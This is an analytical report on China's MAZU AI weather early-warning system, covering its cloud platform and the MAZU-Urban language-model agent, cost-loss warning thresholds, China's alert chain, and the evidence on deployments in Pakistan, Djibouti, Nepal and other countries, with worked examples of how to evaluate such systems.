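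Heat is the best-tested hazard, but most countries have adopted MAZU for other hazards. Sri Lanka needs warnings of rain, wind and cyclones, Pakistan of monsoon rain and floods from glacial lakes, and Mongolia of sandstorms. Only one systematic test and a few case studies cover record rain, and the test's grid is too coarse to resolve a flooded valley. Four systematic tests cover record wind, but they rank the models differently, and in the only one that includes AI ensembles, the ensembles' lead shrinks for the most extreme records. None of the systematic tests covers record gusts, hail, sandstorms or hour-long cloudbursts, and none reports separate results for the eight countries where a version of MAZU is deployed.

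## From forecast to warning

A forecast protects people only if someone decides to issue a warning, the warning reaches those in danger, and they act on it. MAZU's cloud platform covers some of these steps. Liu reports that it has offered more than 200 products in 30 categories since April 2026. CMA groups the products into five modules: monitoring, forecasting, early warning, impact-based service and customisation.

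### One cyclone, five modules

Forecasters in Papua New Guinea used the public version of the platform when Cyclone Maila approached in April 2026.

Lin, Yu and Chen (2026) watched a CMA engineer demonstrate the platform. In *At MAZU's 'birthplace'*, they report that the monitoring module opens on a world map of live Fengyun images and adds data from ground stations. Ruben Wamuni, the meteorologist who told Liu about Fengqing's forecasts of Maila, said the visible and infrared images were particularly effective for tracking the storm.

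The forecasting module shows output from weather centres in China, Europe, the United States and Japan on one screen, with physics-based and AI models side by side. For Maila, Wamuni's service consulted one Chinese model of each kind.

The early-warning module has products for particular hazards, such as heavy rain. Zhao reports that CMA also added flood-risk warnings for major river basins in April. But Papua New Guinea's own weather service issued the official warning for Maila. On 8 April the service had a category 5 warning in force for Bougainville and the islands of Milne Bay, and told people to keep away from the shore and move to higher ground, according to PNG Haus Bung's *Tropical cyclone Maila is now at category 5* (2026).

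The impact-based module estimates the weather's likely impact. During Maila, China's meteorological authorities also sent a preparedness report with recommendations, covering the likely track, when Port Moresby would feel the effects, and the risks there. Wamuni said this saved his colleagues much of the work of compiling information and assessing impacts.

The remaining module, customisation, lets a country choose from more than 100 services, including a malaria-risk monitor, or ask CMA to help develop a new tool. Papua New Guinea had only the public version.

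### What the forecaster decides

A screen full of models doesn't tell a forecaster which one to believe. Counting votes is risky, because models that share training data and starting analyses also tend to share errors. If *n* forecasts have the same error variance *σ*² and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

*σ*² · (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*) / *n*

Averaging four forecasts with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter of that of a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.85 of the original, so four AI models that agree are only slightly more reliable than one.

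Suppose three physics-based models predict 140, 110 and 60 millimetres of rain in a valley tomorrow, and four AI models all predict about 70. The plain average is 84. A forecaster who counts the similar AI forecasts as one gets 95. The latest satellite image then shows that the model that predicted 60 millimetres has the rain band in the wrong place. Without that model, the average is 107. If the weather service issues warnings at 100 millimetres, the forecaster's two adjustments change the decision from no warning to a warning.

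The forecaster also has to allow for the weaknesses of AI forecasts. For example, single AI forecasts tend to underestimate record-breaking weather. The decision to warn stays in the country. WMO's policy on AI keeps the national weather service as the "single authoritative voice" on warnings, according to WMO's *AI-powered meteorology supports Early Warnings for All*. Under that policy, MAZU's output is only advice to the service.

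### From weather to consequences

The worst reported losses from Maila were far from Port Moresby. *Cyclone Maila in Papua New Guinea*, from the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, reports at least 11 deaths, eight of them from one family in a Central Bougainville village struck by a landslide, roughly 1,000 km from the capital. The IFRC, the Red Cross federation, cites reports of ten deaths from flash floods in inland East New Britain. Advice to move away from the sea is right for a storm surge but doesn't help people living below an unstable slope.

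An impact-based forecast tries to identify such places. It combines the hazard (how likely the dangerous weather is), exposure (who or what is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly it would affect them). In the simplest form,

expected harm = probability × number exposed × share harmed

The invented town below lies on a river that may flood tonight.

| Place | Chance of flooding | People | Share who would need rescue | Expected rescues | Risk per person |
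|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, single-storey houses | 30% | 2,000 | 20% | 120 | 6% |
| Market quarter, concrete flats | 10% | 10,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.2% |
| Care home on higher ground | 5% | 80 | 100% | 4 | 5% |

A rainfall map would show the same colour over the whole town. The table shows that the riverside needs boats more than the market quarter does, although far fewer people live by the river. The care home is the least likely place to flood, but each resident is in almost as much danger as someone by the river. Moving 80 frail people also takes hours, so the staff would have to start evacuating first.

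The platform's impact module covers floods, farming, fishing boats, public health, buildings and rail freight. Lin and colleagues give the example of a crate of chocolate sent by rail from Moscow to Chongqing. Before the train leaves, the operator can check where the weather threatens the cargo over at least the next two weeks. This is relatively easy because the railway knows the route and the temperature at which chocolate melts. A flood forecast requires the depth of water on each street, which depends on the riverbed, drains and ground height, and a record of who lives in which kind of building. Errors also multiply, so if the probability, the number exposed and the share harmed are each estimated at half their true value, the expected harm is too low by a factor of eight.

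### How likely is likely enough?

Forecasters and officials rarely know that a disaster is coming, so they need a rule for acting on a probability. The standard one compares the cost of acting with the loss that action would prevent. Suppose that closing a port for a day costs 1 million dollars and saves 20 million if a storm hits. Closing costs 1 million whatever happens. With a storm probability of *p*, staying open costs 20*p* million on average. Closing is therefore cheaper when

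*p* > *C* / *L* = 1 / 20 = 5 per cent

where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* the avoidable loss. Damage that would happen anyway doesn't count. If a storm would do 50 million dollars of damage to the open port and 30 million to the closed one, *L* is still 20 million.

The rule produces many false alarms. Over 100 days that each have a 10 per cent chance of a storm, closing every time costs 100 million dollars and staying open costs about 200 million. Closing is cheaper, but about 90 of the 100 closures will look like mistakes because no storm comes. If each false alarm also does half a million dollars of harm by making people less likely to obey the next warning, the threshold for closing rises to 1.5 / 20.5, or 7.3 per cent.

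Two users with different costs and losses can be right to respond differently to the same forecast. The port should act once the probability reaches 5 per cent, while the relief supplies in the earlier example were worth moving only at 25 per cent. When users get a single forecast without probabilities, such as the one Fengqing provides on the platform, they have to work out the odds themselves.

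Suppose the port needs to be closed in winds above 25 metres per second, and an AI model predicts 21. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second, the chance of winds above 25 is about 9 per cent, which is high enough that the port should close. It should close whenever the forecast is above about 20. A harbourmaster who waits for a forecast of 25 will keep the port open on many days when closing would be cheaper.

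The danger increases if the model also underestimates strong winds. If it predicts 18 metres per second when an unbiased forecast would be 21, the chance of passing 25 appears to be 1 per cent and the port stays open. The average loss is then 1.8 million dollars, when closing would have cost 1 million. Forecasters can correct such a bias if they have compared enough past forecasts with what happened, but they have few cases to compare for the rarest storms, which AI models are most likely to underestimate.

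### The language model in MAZU-Urban

MAZU-Urban, the version for cities, is an AI agent, meaning a large language model that can use other software. It forecasts nothing by itself. Slides by the China Meteorological Administration from 2025 describe how it writes a guide to an approaching hazard:

1. The user chooses a role and a hazard. The system had instructions for two roles and four hazards at the time.
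2. The language model requests current observations and forecasts from other programs. This is known as function calling, and its purpose is to stop the model from inventing the weather.
3. The system draws on a library of 8,500 pieces of knowledge. They come from international standards, from the practice of 11 Chinese cities, and from the weather services of Mongolia and Macao.
4. The model, a version of DeepSeek with 70 billion parameters that runs on the user's own equipment, writes the guide within minutes.

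The weather data come from more than 6,000 stations in WMO's exchange network, two Fengyun satellites, Fengqing and the regional model for Africa. The system also collects official warnings from other countries and searches for reports of damage, which it uses to write disaster bulletins. Users can post these bulletins to social media with one click.

*China's Climate Early Warning AI System* (Gong, 2025) describes three kinds of device that receive the output: an all-in-one machine for weather and emergency services, a tablet for companies such as port operators, and a phone app that gives the public alerts, directions to shelters and emergency numbers. The app is a response to feedback the developers received from weather services, 81 per cent of which mentioned that they had few ways to broadcast a warning.

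CMA has published no error rates for MAZU-Urban's language model. Function calling reduces one kind of error, but the model can still misread a correct number, name a shelter on the wrong side of a river, or give advice that suits Shanghai but not Djibouti. *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (Wang, 2026) reports that foreign partners have asked the developers to improve local language support, text messaging and the accuracy of the warning maps.

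The closest published evidence comes from *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested other systems. It gave language-model agents 600 questions about extreme weather in the United States in 2021. The agents had to identify hazards, predict where and when they would develop, estimate the damage, and recommend a response. The best overall score on the separate tasks was 0.443 out of 1, and no agent scored above 0.29 for prediction. The scores include partial credit; for example, a numerical estimate of twice the true value earns 0.5.

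In 24 cases the agents had to work through the whole chain for a single event, and the best score fell to 0.379. Agents that did better in the first two steps also tended to estimate the damage better, which suggests that early mistakes carry through to later steps.

The test also gives some support to MAZU-Urban's design. Access to records of earlier disasters raised one agent's decision score from 0.253 to 0.554, and a library of local experience could help in the same way. But MAZU-Urban's library comes mostly from Chinese cities and international standards, so a user in East Africa would probably benefit less until it contains East African cases. Ni's team used small, cheap models. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but they run in large data centres that a weather service can't reach if it loses its internet connection.

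Ni and colleagues want qualified people to keep the authority to decide. CMA's slides have a similar slogan, "Empower, not replace", and one-click posting implies that a person clicks. Other descriptions are less clear. Wang lists "real-time automated weather alert broadcasting" among MAZU-Urban's functions. The state broadcaster CCTV reports that the second version of Djibouti's system adds *zizhu* warning, a Chinese word that can mean either "independent" or "automatic". This could mean that Djibouti can now issue warnings without China's help, or that the system can issue them without a forecaster. CMA has not published a rule on who must approve a message before the public receives it. A weather service that adopts MAZU should settle this first, because false alarms reduce public trust whether a person or a machine issues them.

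### How warnings travel in China

China has a single national platform for emergency warnings, which connects the national, provincial, city and county levels with 22 ministries. Weather warnings are blue, yellow, orange or red, in ascending order of danger. The platform uses the Common Alerting Protocol, an international format that divides a warning into fixed fields such as the hazard, its severity and urgency, the area affected and the recommended action. Computers can then turn one message into a phone alert, a television banner and a loudspeaker announcement without anyone retyping it.

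Orange and red warnings also trigger what Chen, the head of CMA, calls the "call-and-response" protocol. Staff telephone the officials responsible for the area, who must confirm receipt and act at once. The protocol is meant to make specific people accountable and keep warnings from sitting unread on a website. To reach the public, the authorities use text messages, broadcasts, apps and about 490,000 loudspeakers, a figure from Zeng's launch slides. Where these fail, community workers knock on doors, beat gongs and blow whistles.

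Chen gives several measures of how well the system works:

| Measure | CMA's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time for severe convective weather, such as thunderstorms and hail, in 2023 | 43 minutes | False alarms |
| Population covered | 99.12% | Whether people receive, understand and obey a warning |
| Time for a red alert to reach emergency managers | Under 1 minute | The time they take to act |
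| Officials who confirmed receipt of high-level alerts | 580,000 | How many did not answer |

Coverage means that warnings can reach a person through at least one main channel, such as a mobile network or a loudspeaker. Even by this generous definition, the system does not cover 0.88 per cent of the population, or about 12 million people. It also sends 28 billion messages a year, or some 20 for every person in China, so people may stop paying attention to them.

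Shanghai reports a much longer lead time. Cao Yuan, who heads the city's centre for AI in meteorology, told China Daily that the AI models in MAZU-Urban had raised the average for severe convective weather to more than four hours. His figure is for forecasts, so it isn't comparable with CMA's, which is for public warnings.

CMA's main example of success is Super Typhoon Yagi, which struck the island province of Hainan in September 2024. Chen writes that CMA identified the high-risk areas three days ahead and warned that Yagi would probably be the strongest typhoon to hit South China in a decade. Local governments then suspended classes, work, business, transport and markets. Guangdong and Hainan evacuated more than a million people before the storm arrived, and every fishing boat returned to port. Hainan reported 4 deaths and 95 injuries.

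Four deaths is low for so strong a storm, and the evacuation very likely saved lives. It is impossible to tell how many without knowing what would have happened otherwise, and sturdy buildings also helped. Yagi was also a favourable case for warnings, because a large typhoon gives days of notice and is obviously dangerous.

Chen also cites an estimate, from an outside evaluator he does not name, that the warnings for Yagi prevented losses of $1.26 billion. He puts the economic benefits of all China's weather warnings in 2024 at $83.6 billion and calls the assessment independent, but in a footnote he attributes it to CMA and the National Bureau of Statistics.

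### The Beijing floods of July 2025

The same national system was in place when days of heavy rain flooded the mountainous north of Beijing in late July 2025, around the time CMA launched MAZU in Shanghai. The city evacuated more than 80,000 people. On 31 July officials announced that 44 people had died, 31 of them at a home for the elderly in Taishitun, a town in Miyun district.

Yu Weiguo, the Communist Party secretary of Miyun, told reporters that the town centre had been safe for so long that the evacuation plan did not include the home. He admitted that the plan had gaps and that officials had not understood extreme weather well enough. By his account, they had misjudged who was at risk. A home with a mobile signal or a loudspeaker nearby counts towards the 99.12 per cent even if no one has arranged to carry its residents out.

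The planners judged the danger from past floods, and this flood was worse. AI weather models can make a similar mistake with record-breaking weather. An impact-based forecast might have drawn attention to the home, as in the invented town above, but only if someone had marked it on the map as a place where nobody could leave without help.

The Chinese researchers Ouyang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *A People-Centered Collaborative Framework* that China's cities still clearly fall short in getting warnings to people and getting people to understand and follow them. The causes they list include too little use of impact-based forecasts and a lack of legal protection for those who act in good faith. The lack of protection matters for the cost-loss rule, because an official who may be punished for a needless evacuation will wait for a much higher probability than 5 per cent, even when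 5 per cent is the right threshold for the town.

### Which institutions come with the software?

CMA presents MAZU as more than technology, and its head of international cooperation, Zhang Xingying, calls it a body of experience, measures and emergency plans, according to Southeast Net, a news site in Fujian province. China's contribution includes a model in which the Communist Party leads, the government directs, departments coordinate and society takes part. According to Zeng's slides, CMA has encoded these methods in the language model and included them in textbooks.

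Fujian's "1262" routine is one of the more practical methods. Twelve hours before dangerous weather, forecasters name the townships most at risk. Six hours before, the authorities put rescue teams in position, and two hours before, they organise a full evacuation. Fujian's weather service says the routine is now part of MAZU's toolbox. It would suit a typhoon or a broad band of monsoon rain, but a country would need a shorter routine for a thunderstorm that gives 43 minutes' notice.

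The table shows how much remains for the recipient to provide.

| Part of China's system | What MAZU offers | What the country must add |
|---|---|---|
| Many channels to the public | A phone app, social media posts, satellite messages for places without a network | Agreements with phone companies and broadcasters, sirens or loudspeakers |
| Planned responses | The 1262 routine, training, written guides | Shelters, vehicles, drills, local plans |
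| Calls that officials must answer | A description of the protocol | A legal duty to act, an up-to-date list of names, someone on call at night |
| Coordination between ministries | Advice from China's experience | A body with authority over the ministries |

The items in the right-hand column take years to put in place and depend on domestic politics. China set up coordination among 28 ministries in 2010, fifteen years before it launched MAZU. A country with a different form of government can't copy the party's role, and doesn't need to if its disaster agency has the power to order an evacuation. Celeste Saulo, the head of the WMO, said at the launch of the upgraded platform that other countries would have to adapt the system because they could not replicate it exactly.

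CMA recognises the problem. An explainer on MAZU by the state news agency Xinhua lists weak links in other countries' warning systems, including forecasting and emergency services that work separately, warnings that lead to no action, and projects that nobody maintains after completion. Software can help with the first if both services see the same information. CCTV News reports that Pakistan has connected its version of MAZU to both emergency response and daily forecasting.

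A country could run a drill to find out what it still lacks. The weather service would send a mock red warning at two in the morning, count the officials who answer the telephone and the villages that hear the message, and measure how long a care home takes to move its residents.

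## What MAZU has done in the countries that use it

By October 2026, CMA had counted eight countries with their own version of MAZU. Many more had tried the cloud platform or the city version, MAZU-Urban. Chinese officials and newspapers cite several totals, which measure different things.

| Number of countries | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Countries and territories trying MAZU-Urban | From January 2025 |
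| More than 40 | Countries whose weather services had used the cloud platform | July 2026 |
| 58 | Countries testing the cloud platform | November 2026 |
| 7, then 8 | Countries with a customised version | July and October 2026 |
| 30 | Countries where China has pledged to deploy MAZU | By 2031 |

A country can appear in several rows, so adding the numbers together would count some countries more than once.

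### What the counts mean

The figure of 35 goes back to the China Meteorological Administration's *AI Agent for Urban Multi-Hazard Early Warning* (2025), a set of slides from that August. The developers wrote that 35 WMO members had "tested and evaluated" MAZU-Urban, but gave no results. A year later, Jiefang Daily gave the same number, 35 countries and regions, but described them as using the system.

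Even a report of a trial may be weak evidence that a country is using MAZU. Wang wrote in June 2026 that teams in Nigeria were piloting the system to help predict floods, but in the same article Francis Bassey Etim, an adviser to a Nigerian parliamentary committee on disasters, looked forward to the day "when this agent comes to my country".

The cloud figures are just as imprecise. According to Xinhua's *China provides climate forecasts to support Nepal's post-mudslide relief* (2026), the "more than 40" countries are those whose weather services have accessed MAZU through the cloud since 2024. A service that logged in once counts the same as one that uses the platform daily. CMA could resolve this by publishing how many services log in each week.

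In April 2026, Meteorological Technology International named five countries with customised versions of MAZU: Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan and Sri Lanka. By June the total was seven, with Mongolia and Djibouti added. Both had already received MAZU-Urban in 2025, so CMA didn't necessarily make two new deliveries that spring.

The eighth country is almost certainly Nepal, although CMA's announcements don't name all eight. CMA's head, Chen, still gave the total as seven when CMA announced the delivery of Nepal's version on 22 September, according to Xinhua's *China delivers customized MAZU early warning solution to Nepal* (2026). By the end of October the total was eight, and there is no sign of another delivery in those weeks. The next countries may be in Central Asia, where CMA plans to introduce MAZU in 2026 and 2027 under a plan it presented in September.

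### What "deployed" means

"Deployed" can describe a system that forecasters use every day or one that isn't finished. In July, Peng wrote that the seven countries, including Sri Lanka, had "physically woven" the system into their daily operations. But on 1 November Xinhua reported that Sri Lanka's hardware had only just arrived, that developers were still working on the customised software, and that the system should enter service by the end of 2026.

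| Country | Main purpose of its version | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Monsoon rain, glacial lake floods | In use since about early 2025 |
| Djibouti | Port and city warnings | First version serves the port; upgrade due by the end of 2026 |
| Ethiopia | Heavy rain, farming, river basins, aviation | Installed; forecasters have begun making short-range forecasts with it |
| Jordan | Warnings in Arabic | The head of the weather service says forecasters use its models |
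| Mongolia | Sandstorms, floods, severe winters | Still in testing in June 2026 |
| Solomon Islands | Monitoring, forecasting and warning | No public account from its forecasters |
| Sri Lanka | Rain, heat, wind and cyclones, with a focus on aviation | Not yet in service on 1 November 2026 |
| Nepal | Mountain hazards | Cloud version supported relief work; customised version delivered in September 2026 |

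Only Pakistan and Djibouti have clear evidence of regular use over many months.

### Pakistan

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) and the Pakistan Meteorological Department (PMD) have worked on a joint cloud system since 2023, two years before CMA introduced the name MAZU, according to Dawn's *early warning system ready to tackle climate change issue*. Pakistani experts helped build it, and two of them, Sohail Babar Cheema and Syed Zeeshan Haider, spent three weeks at CMA on the work, according to CMA's *CMA and PMD Cooperate in Joint Development of Cloud-based Early Warning System*. The system gives forecasters local data, physics-based and AI forecasts, programs that identify severe weather, and tools for sending warnings.

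Liu reports that the platform also takes in Pakistan's own radar and satellite observations. According to the news agency INP, the platform can track storms, map floods, and produce warning bulletins that combine model output with forecasters' interpretation. Its designers also allowed for slow internet connections.

Furrukh Bashir, PMD's head of research, told Lin and colleagues that forecasters used to have plenty of information but had to collect it from separate workstations in different formats. He told Malik (2026), in *Asia-Pacific Community*, that PMD was already forecasting well and that MAZU made the work faster. This benefit is believable and doesn't depend on the AI models being more accurate than the older ones.

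Lin and colleagues report that Bashir said MAZU improved the analysis of rain and flash-flood risk during the 2026 monsoon and gave the disaster authorities extra days to organise evacuations. The article gives no example of a flood, a date or the number of days gained. Extra days are plausible for a flood that travels down a long river, but a flash flood usually develops within hours. PMD could test the claim by checking whether the first warnings came longer before floods in 2026 than in earlier years.

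The comparison would need care, because the system may have changed during the season. Khan (2026) reported in Urdu for Express News on 19 July, after the monsoon had begun, that PMD had announced an AI multi-hazard warning system with Chinese support.

Malik also interviewed two people who had acted on PMD's warnings. Riaz Hussain, a farmer in Punjab, said he had saved a lot of money by following the department's advice through the wheat season. Rustom Baloch, in Balochistan, moved his family and valuables before a flash flood. PMD issued forecasts and warnings long before it had MAZU, so these accounts don't show that the system helped either man.

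### No deaths in the equipped valleys

The only claim about lives saved concerns Pakistan's glacial lakes. These lakes form where ice or loose rock holds back meltwater, and if this natural dam breaks, the water can destroy villages far down the valley. Hot weather and heavy rain raise the risk, but a weather model can't detect a weakening dam, so warnings also depend on instruments in the valleys.

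Associated Press of Pakistan reports in *China's meteorological tech emerges as effective solution for hotter, riskier summer* that PMD issued 15 or 16 alerts based on the cloud system during the 2025 flood season. PMD's director general, Muhammad Afzaal Karori, said no deaths or injuries had been reported in the valleys that had the instruments and forecasting systems.

This was not all due to MAZU. A separate project called GLOF-II, backed by the UN Development Programme, put 286 warning systems in 24 valleys at a total cost of $37 million, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan installs 286 early warning systems across 24 valleys in KP, GB*. Pakistan's climate ministry plans to hand these systems over to PMD. Karori's valleys are probably among the 24, so water sensors and sirens may have mattered more than weather forecasts. Dawn reported that Karori credited PMD's glacial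 flood warning system with predicting the 5 June 2026 outburst at Hispar Glacier.

A season without casualties could also be luck. Suppose each of 24 valleys has a 5 per cent chance of a deadly flood in any season, and the warnings have no effect at all. If the floods are independent, the chance that all 24 valleys escape is

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

So even if the warnings were useless, about three seasons in ten would pass without deaths. Stronger evidence would come from several seasons of data on valleys with and without the equipment, including the number of dangerous floods in each.

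### Djibouti's port

Djibouti's first version of MAZU was based on MAZU-Urban. After visiting the city, port and airport, the Chinese team improved its assessments of heat and strong wind and added a warning module for the port, Xinhua reports. The system can send graded warnings to port managers and work crews 24 hours ahead. Mohamed Ismail Nour, the director of Djibouti's weather service, called it very practical and said that China had trained several of his staff.

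MAZU serves the Doraleh Multi-Purpose Port in Djibouti, where hot, dry winds and sandstorms can stop work. Jiefang Daily reports that the port receives separate forecasts for the anchorages, the main shipping channels and the cranes.

Ports are among the easiest places to measure the value of weather warnings because they already record when work stops. The Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan estimates that its own warning system added 98 hours of working time in 2024, worth 370 million yuan ($51 million), according to the Fujian Provincial Government. Djibouti has not published a similar estimate.

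Hours of extra work would not be enough to judge the system by. Suppose the cranes at a port are unsafe in strong wind for 240 hours a year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours closed in dangerous wind | 200 | 190 |
| Hours closed in safe wind | 100 | 50 |
| Hours open in dangerous wind | 40 | 50 |

In this invented case, the port gains 60 hours of work, but 10 of those hours are in dangerous wind. A fair assessment of the Djibouti system would need data on the wind at the cranes as well as the port's working hours.

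### Mongolia, Ethiopia, Jordan and the Solomon Islands

A team from Shanghai installed Mongolia's system in Ulaanbaatar in October 2025, three months after the handover. Wang reported in June 2026 that the developers were adapting it to track available grazing and warn herders. They aim to reduce losses in a *dzud*, an extreme winter that kills large numbers of livestock. Oyunjargal Lamjav, who heads the forecasting department, said that her service had started testing the system and that it had given "many useful hints". She hoped to make it more accurate. Her comments suggest that the service finds MAZU helpful but doesn't yet rely on it.

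Asaminew Teshome, deputy director of the Ethiopian Meteorological Institute, told Xinhua that the institute had installed MAZU and that Chinese experts had trained its staff. Forecasters can now combine satellite data with readings from Ethiopian weather stations. They have also begun to use MAZU for forecasts of the next few hours, though Asaminew gave no accuracy figures.

Liu and Xinhua both list marine services among the uses in Ethiopia, which has no coast. The services could be for its lakes or merchant ships, but Liu and Xinhua may be repeating the platform's standard list of services. The presence of a service in a national version doesn't show that anyone there needs or uses it.

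Less is known about MAZU's use in the other two countries. Jordan's version can send warnings in Arabic, according to Liu. The Solomon Islands' version covers monitoring, forecasting and warning, and Fujian province has shared its experience of marine forecasting. Chinese accounts of this project describe its functions but not its results.

### Sri Lanka and Nepal

Work on Sri Lanka's version began in late 2025. It combines the cloud platform with the all-in-one box because parts of the country have unreliable internet and the weather service has limited computing power. The system is not yet in service, but Southeast Net reports that it will serve shipping and farming as well as aviation.

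Any later improvement in Sri Lanka may be hard to attribute to MAZU, because India also plans to help the country build a nationwide early-warning and emergency system (Daily FT, *India to help Sri Lanka build countrywide disaster early warning system*, 2026). If both systems start within a year or two of each other and flood deaths fall, the total alone won't show which system helped. Records of who issued each warning and how it reached people would make this easier to judge.

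Nepal received MAZU after a glacier broke on 26 August 2026, about 5,200 metres up on the mountain Langtang Lirung. The falling ice and rock grew into a debris flow that struck the border crossing with China. At Nepal's request, CMA produced a cloud version of MAZU in three days. It supplied satellite images, measurements of rain and soil dryness, and Fengshun's daily temperature and rainfall forecasts for up to 60 days ahead.

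Images and rainfall forecasts for the next few days are clearly useful to rescuers working below unstable slopes, but daily forecasts for the second month are not, because even the best models have little skill in predicting weekly rainfall three weeks ahead. Bikash Nepal, a senior meteorologist at Nepal's weather service, called China's quick response "very important and highly appreciable" in Xinhua's *Asia-Pacific Community* (2026). He also hoped China would share more observations, including radar data.

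The episode shows that CMA can provide help within days. Nepal received MAZU after the disaster, so it could not have been used to warn people. A weather warning system would probably not have predicted the collapse anyway, because the immediate cause was a fractured glacier.

### Cyclone Maila in Papua New Guinea

The best-documented use of the public cloud platform was during Cyclone Maila in April 2026. Ruben Wamuni praised how Fengqing captured the rise and fall of the wind over Port Moresby, but he gave no wind speeds, rainfall amounts or lead times. A good forecast for the capital is also weak evidence about warnings in the distant places where people died.

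His account leaves open whether MAZU improved the wind forecast. Suppose the wind at the airport peaked at 20 metres per second at noon. Three days earlier, one model had predicted a peak of 17 at six in the evening, and another had predicted 19 at three in the afternoon. Both predicted the wind's rise and fall, but the second was more accurate. If Fengqing was the first model and the service already had the second, MAZU added little to the wind forecast. Comparing the archived forecasts with the airport's hourly readings would show whether MAZU improved the forecast for this storm.

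Experts in China helped produce the preparedness report that Wamuni also praised. Offering the same help to 58 countries may be hard, especially if several face storms at once.

### Testimony and measurements

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of MAZU's accuracy abroad, its false alarms, or its effect on deaths and losses. Most of the evidence comes from statements by forecasters and officials, many of them to Chinese state media. They know their work and have no obvious reason to invent a benefit, but their services receive the system and training from China, and journalists are more likely to ask about a successful forecast than a missed storm.

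The forecasters' testimony is most convincing when it concerns their own work. Bashir knows whether his staff spend less time collecting data, but no one can tell from a few storms whether MAZU's rainfall forecasts are better than ECMWF's.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also praised the project. According to Xinhua, he said in July that China's platforms, satellites and AI models had helped dozens of countries strengthen their warning systems, but he gave no measure of the improvement.

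Niu told Sixth Tone that his team works with local weather agencies to "conduct independent evaluations", but none of the results is public. Such evaluations are useful, though not independent in the usual sense, because the developers help run them.

There are more figures for places in China. Southeast Net reports that in Putian, the city in Fujian where the goddess's main temple stands, rainstorm warnings had a hit rate of 98.9 per cent and came 107 minutes ahead on average. The hit rate is the share of rainstorms for which there was a warning. It leaves out false alarms, so a city could score 100 per cent by issuing a warning every day. Suppose Putian had 1,000 rainstorms and warned of 989:

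| False alarms | Hit rate | Threat score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9% | 989 / 1,100 = 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 989 / 2,000 = 0.49 |
| 3,000 | 98.9% | 989 / 4,000 = 0.25 |

The number of false alarms in this table is invented, and the article doesn't include the real one. Putian's figures also depend on a dense local observing network, so they don't show how well MAZU works in Ethiopia or the Solomon Islands.

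### A test against India's weather stations

*MAUSAM*, the comparison of AI models with Indian measurements, is a good example of a local test. Aman Gupta, Aditi Sheshadri and Dhruv Suri of Stanford University tested seven models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora, AIFS and two versions of FourCastNet. They didn't test Fengqing or any other part of MAZU.

The researchers compared forecasts for 2022 with temperature and wind readings from 458 Indian weather stations. They also checked rainfall forecasts against rain gauges during the monsoons of 2022 and 2024, and AIFS's cloud forecasts against images from an Indian satellite. Errors were 15 to 45 per cent larger when measured against the stations than against ERA5, the models' usual training data. Developers who report only errors against ERA5 can therefore make their models look more accurate than they are for people on the ground.

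Some of the difference has a simple cause. A station measures the weather at one point, while a model predicts an average over a cell about 25 km wide. Suppose a forecast has a typical error of 2°C for the cell's average, and the station typically differs from that average by 1.5°C. If the two errors are independent, the typical error at the station is

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5°C

That is 25 per cent larger, although the forecast for the cell is no worse. A person at the station still experiences the full error. Forecasters can reduce it by learning how each place usually differs from its surroundings, but only if they have measurements from that place.

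No model was best at everything. AIFS and Aurora had the smallest errors for temperature, FourCastNet and GraphCast for the east–west wind, and AIFS for the north–south wind. A weather service that needs heat warnings might therefore choose a different model from a service that mainly needs wind forecasts.

The rainfall results are the most relevant to MAZU. The researchers compared GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS, and found that all three predicted India's total daily rainfall well one day ahead. The models did worse locally and all missed extreme rain in the southern state of Kerala towards the end of July, for instance. Too much light rain in a forecast can offset too little heavy rain, so the national total may be right even when the flood forecast is wrong.

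A weather service that chooses a model by its average error can also end up with the weakest one for floods. In 2024, GraphCast had the smallest average error for rain one day ahead in all four regions the researchers examined, but it underestimated the heaviest rain the most of the three models. AIFS came closest to the measured frequency of heavy rain.

One monsoon season was also not enough to rank the models. GraphCast had smaller errors than AIFS at most lead times in 2022, but AIFS did better at longer lead times in 2024.

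The test also found that AIFS's forecasts put the highest temperature about 5 degrees too low during a heatwave in Delhi in May 2022. Fengqing may have the same problem, because it too produces a forecast every six hours. Forecasts for 06:00 and 12:00 universal time fall at 11:30 and 17:30 in Delhi, on either side of the afternoon peak. Sri Lanka is in the same time zone, and Pakistan is half an hour behind. Forecasters in both countries would have to estimate the afternoon maximum separately before issuing a heat warning.

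The researchers also looked at two cyclones of May 2021, Tauktae and Yaas. Seven days before landfall, GenCast's ensemble suggested that neither storm would reach India. Four days before, almost all the models correctly predicted which states the storms would hit. These are only two storms, but they suggest that forecasters near the Bay of Bengal should be careful with AI forecasts of a cyclone's track a week ahead.

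Some of the models' apparent excess of rain in the *MAUSAM* study may be measurement error, because rain gauges can miss some of the rain in strong wind and the Indian network has gaps. The researchers also tested forecasts rather than warnings, so their results can't show whether forecasters would have corrected the errors or whether people would have acted.

### What a MAZU user would need to repeat the test

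A weather service would need five sets of data:

1. The forecasts exactly as MAZU issued them, rather than later reruns, with the starting time, lead time and model version.
2. Measurements of rain, wind and temperature, preferably every hour, from stations whose readings the developers didn't use to adjust the forecasts.
3. Forecasts from another system for the same days, such as ECMWF's, or from whatever the service used before MAZU.
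4. A log of every warning, with its time, area and level, together with the dangerous weather for which the service issued no warning.
5. Records of deaths, damage and evacuations, with places and times.

The first three would be enough to repeat most of *MAUSAM*. With the warning log, researchers could also count misses and false alarms, and they would need the records of losses to support any claim about lives saved.

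Saving the forecasts need not take much storage. A complete 15-day forecast from Fengqing contains about 72 million numbers for each of 60 steps, or roughly 17 gigabytes uncompressed, but a service with 50 stations could save only the values for those places. Five quantities at 50 stations over 60 steps come to 15,000 numbers, which would fit in a small spreadsheet.

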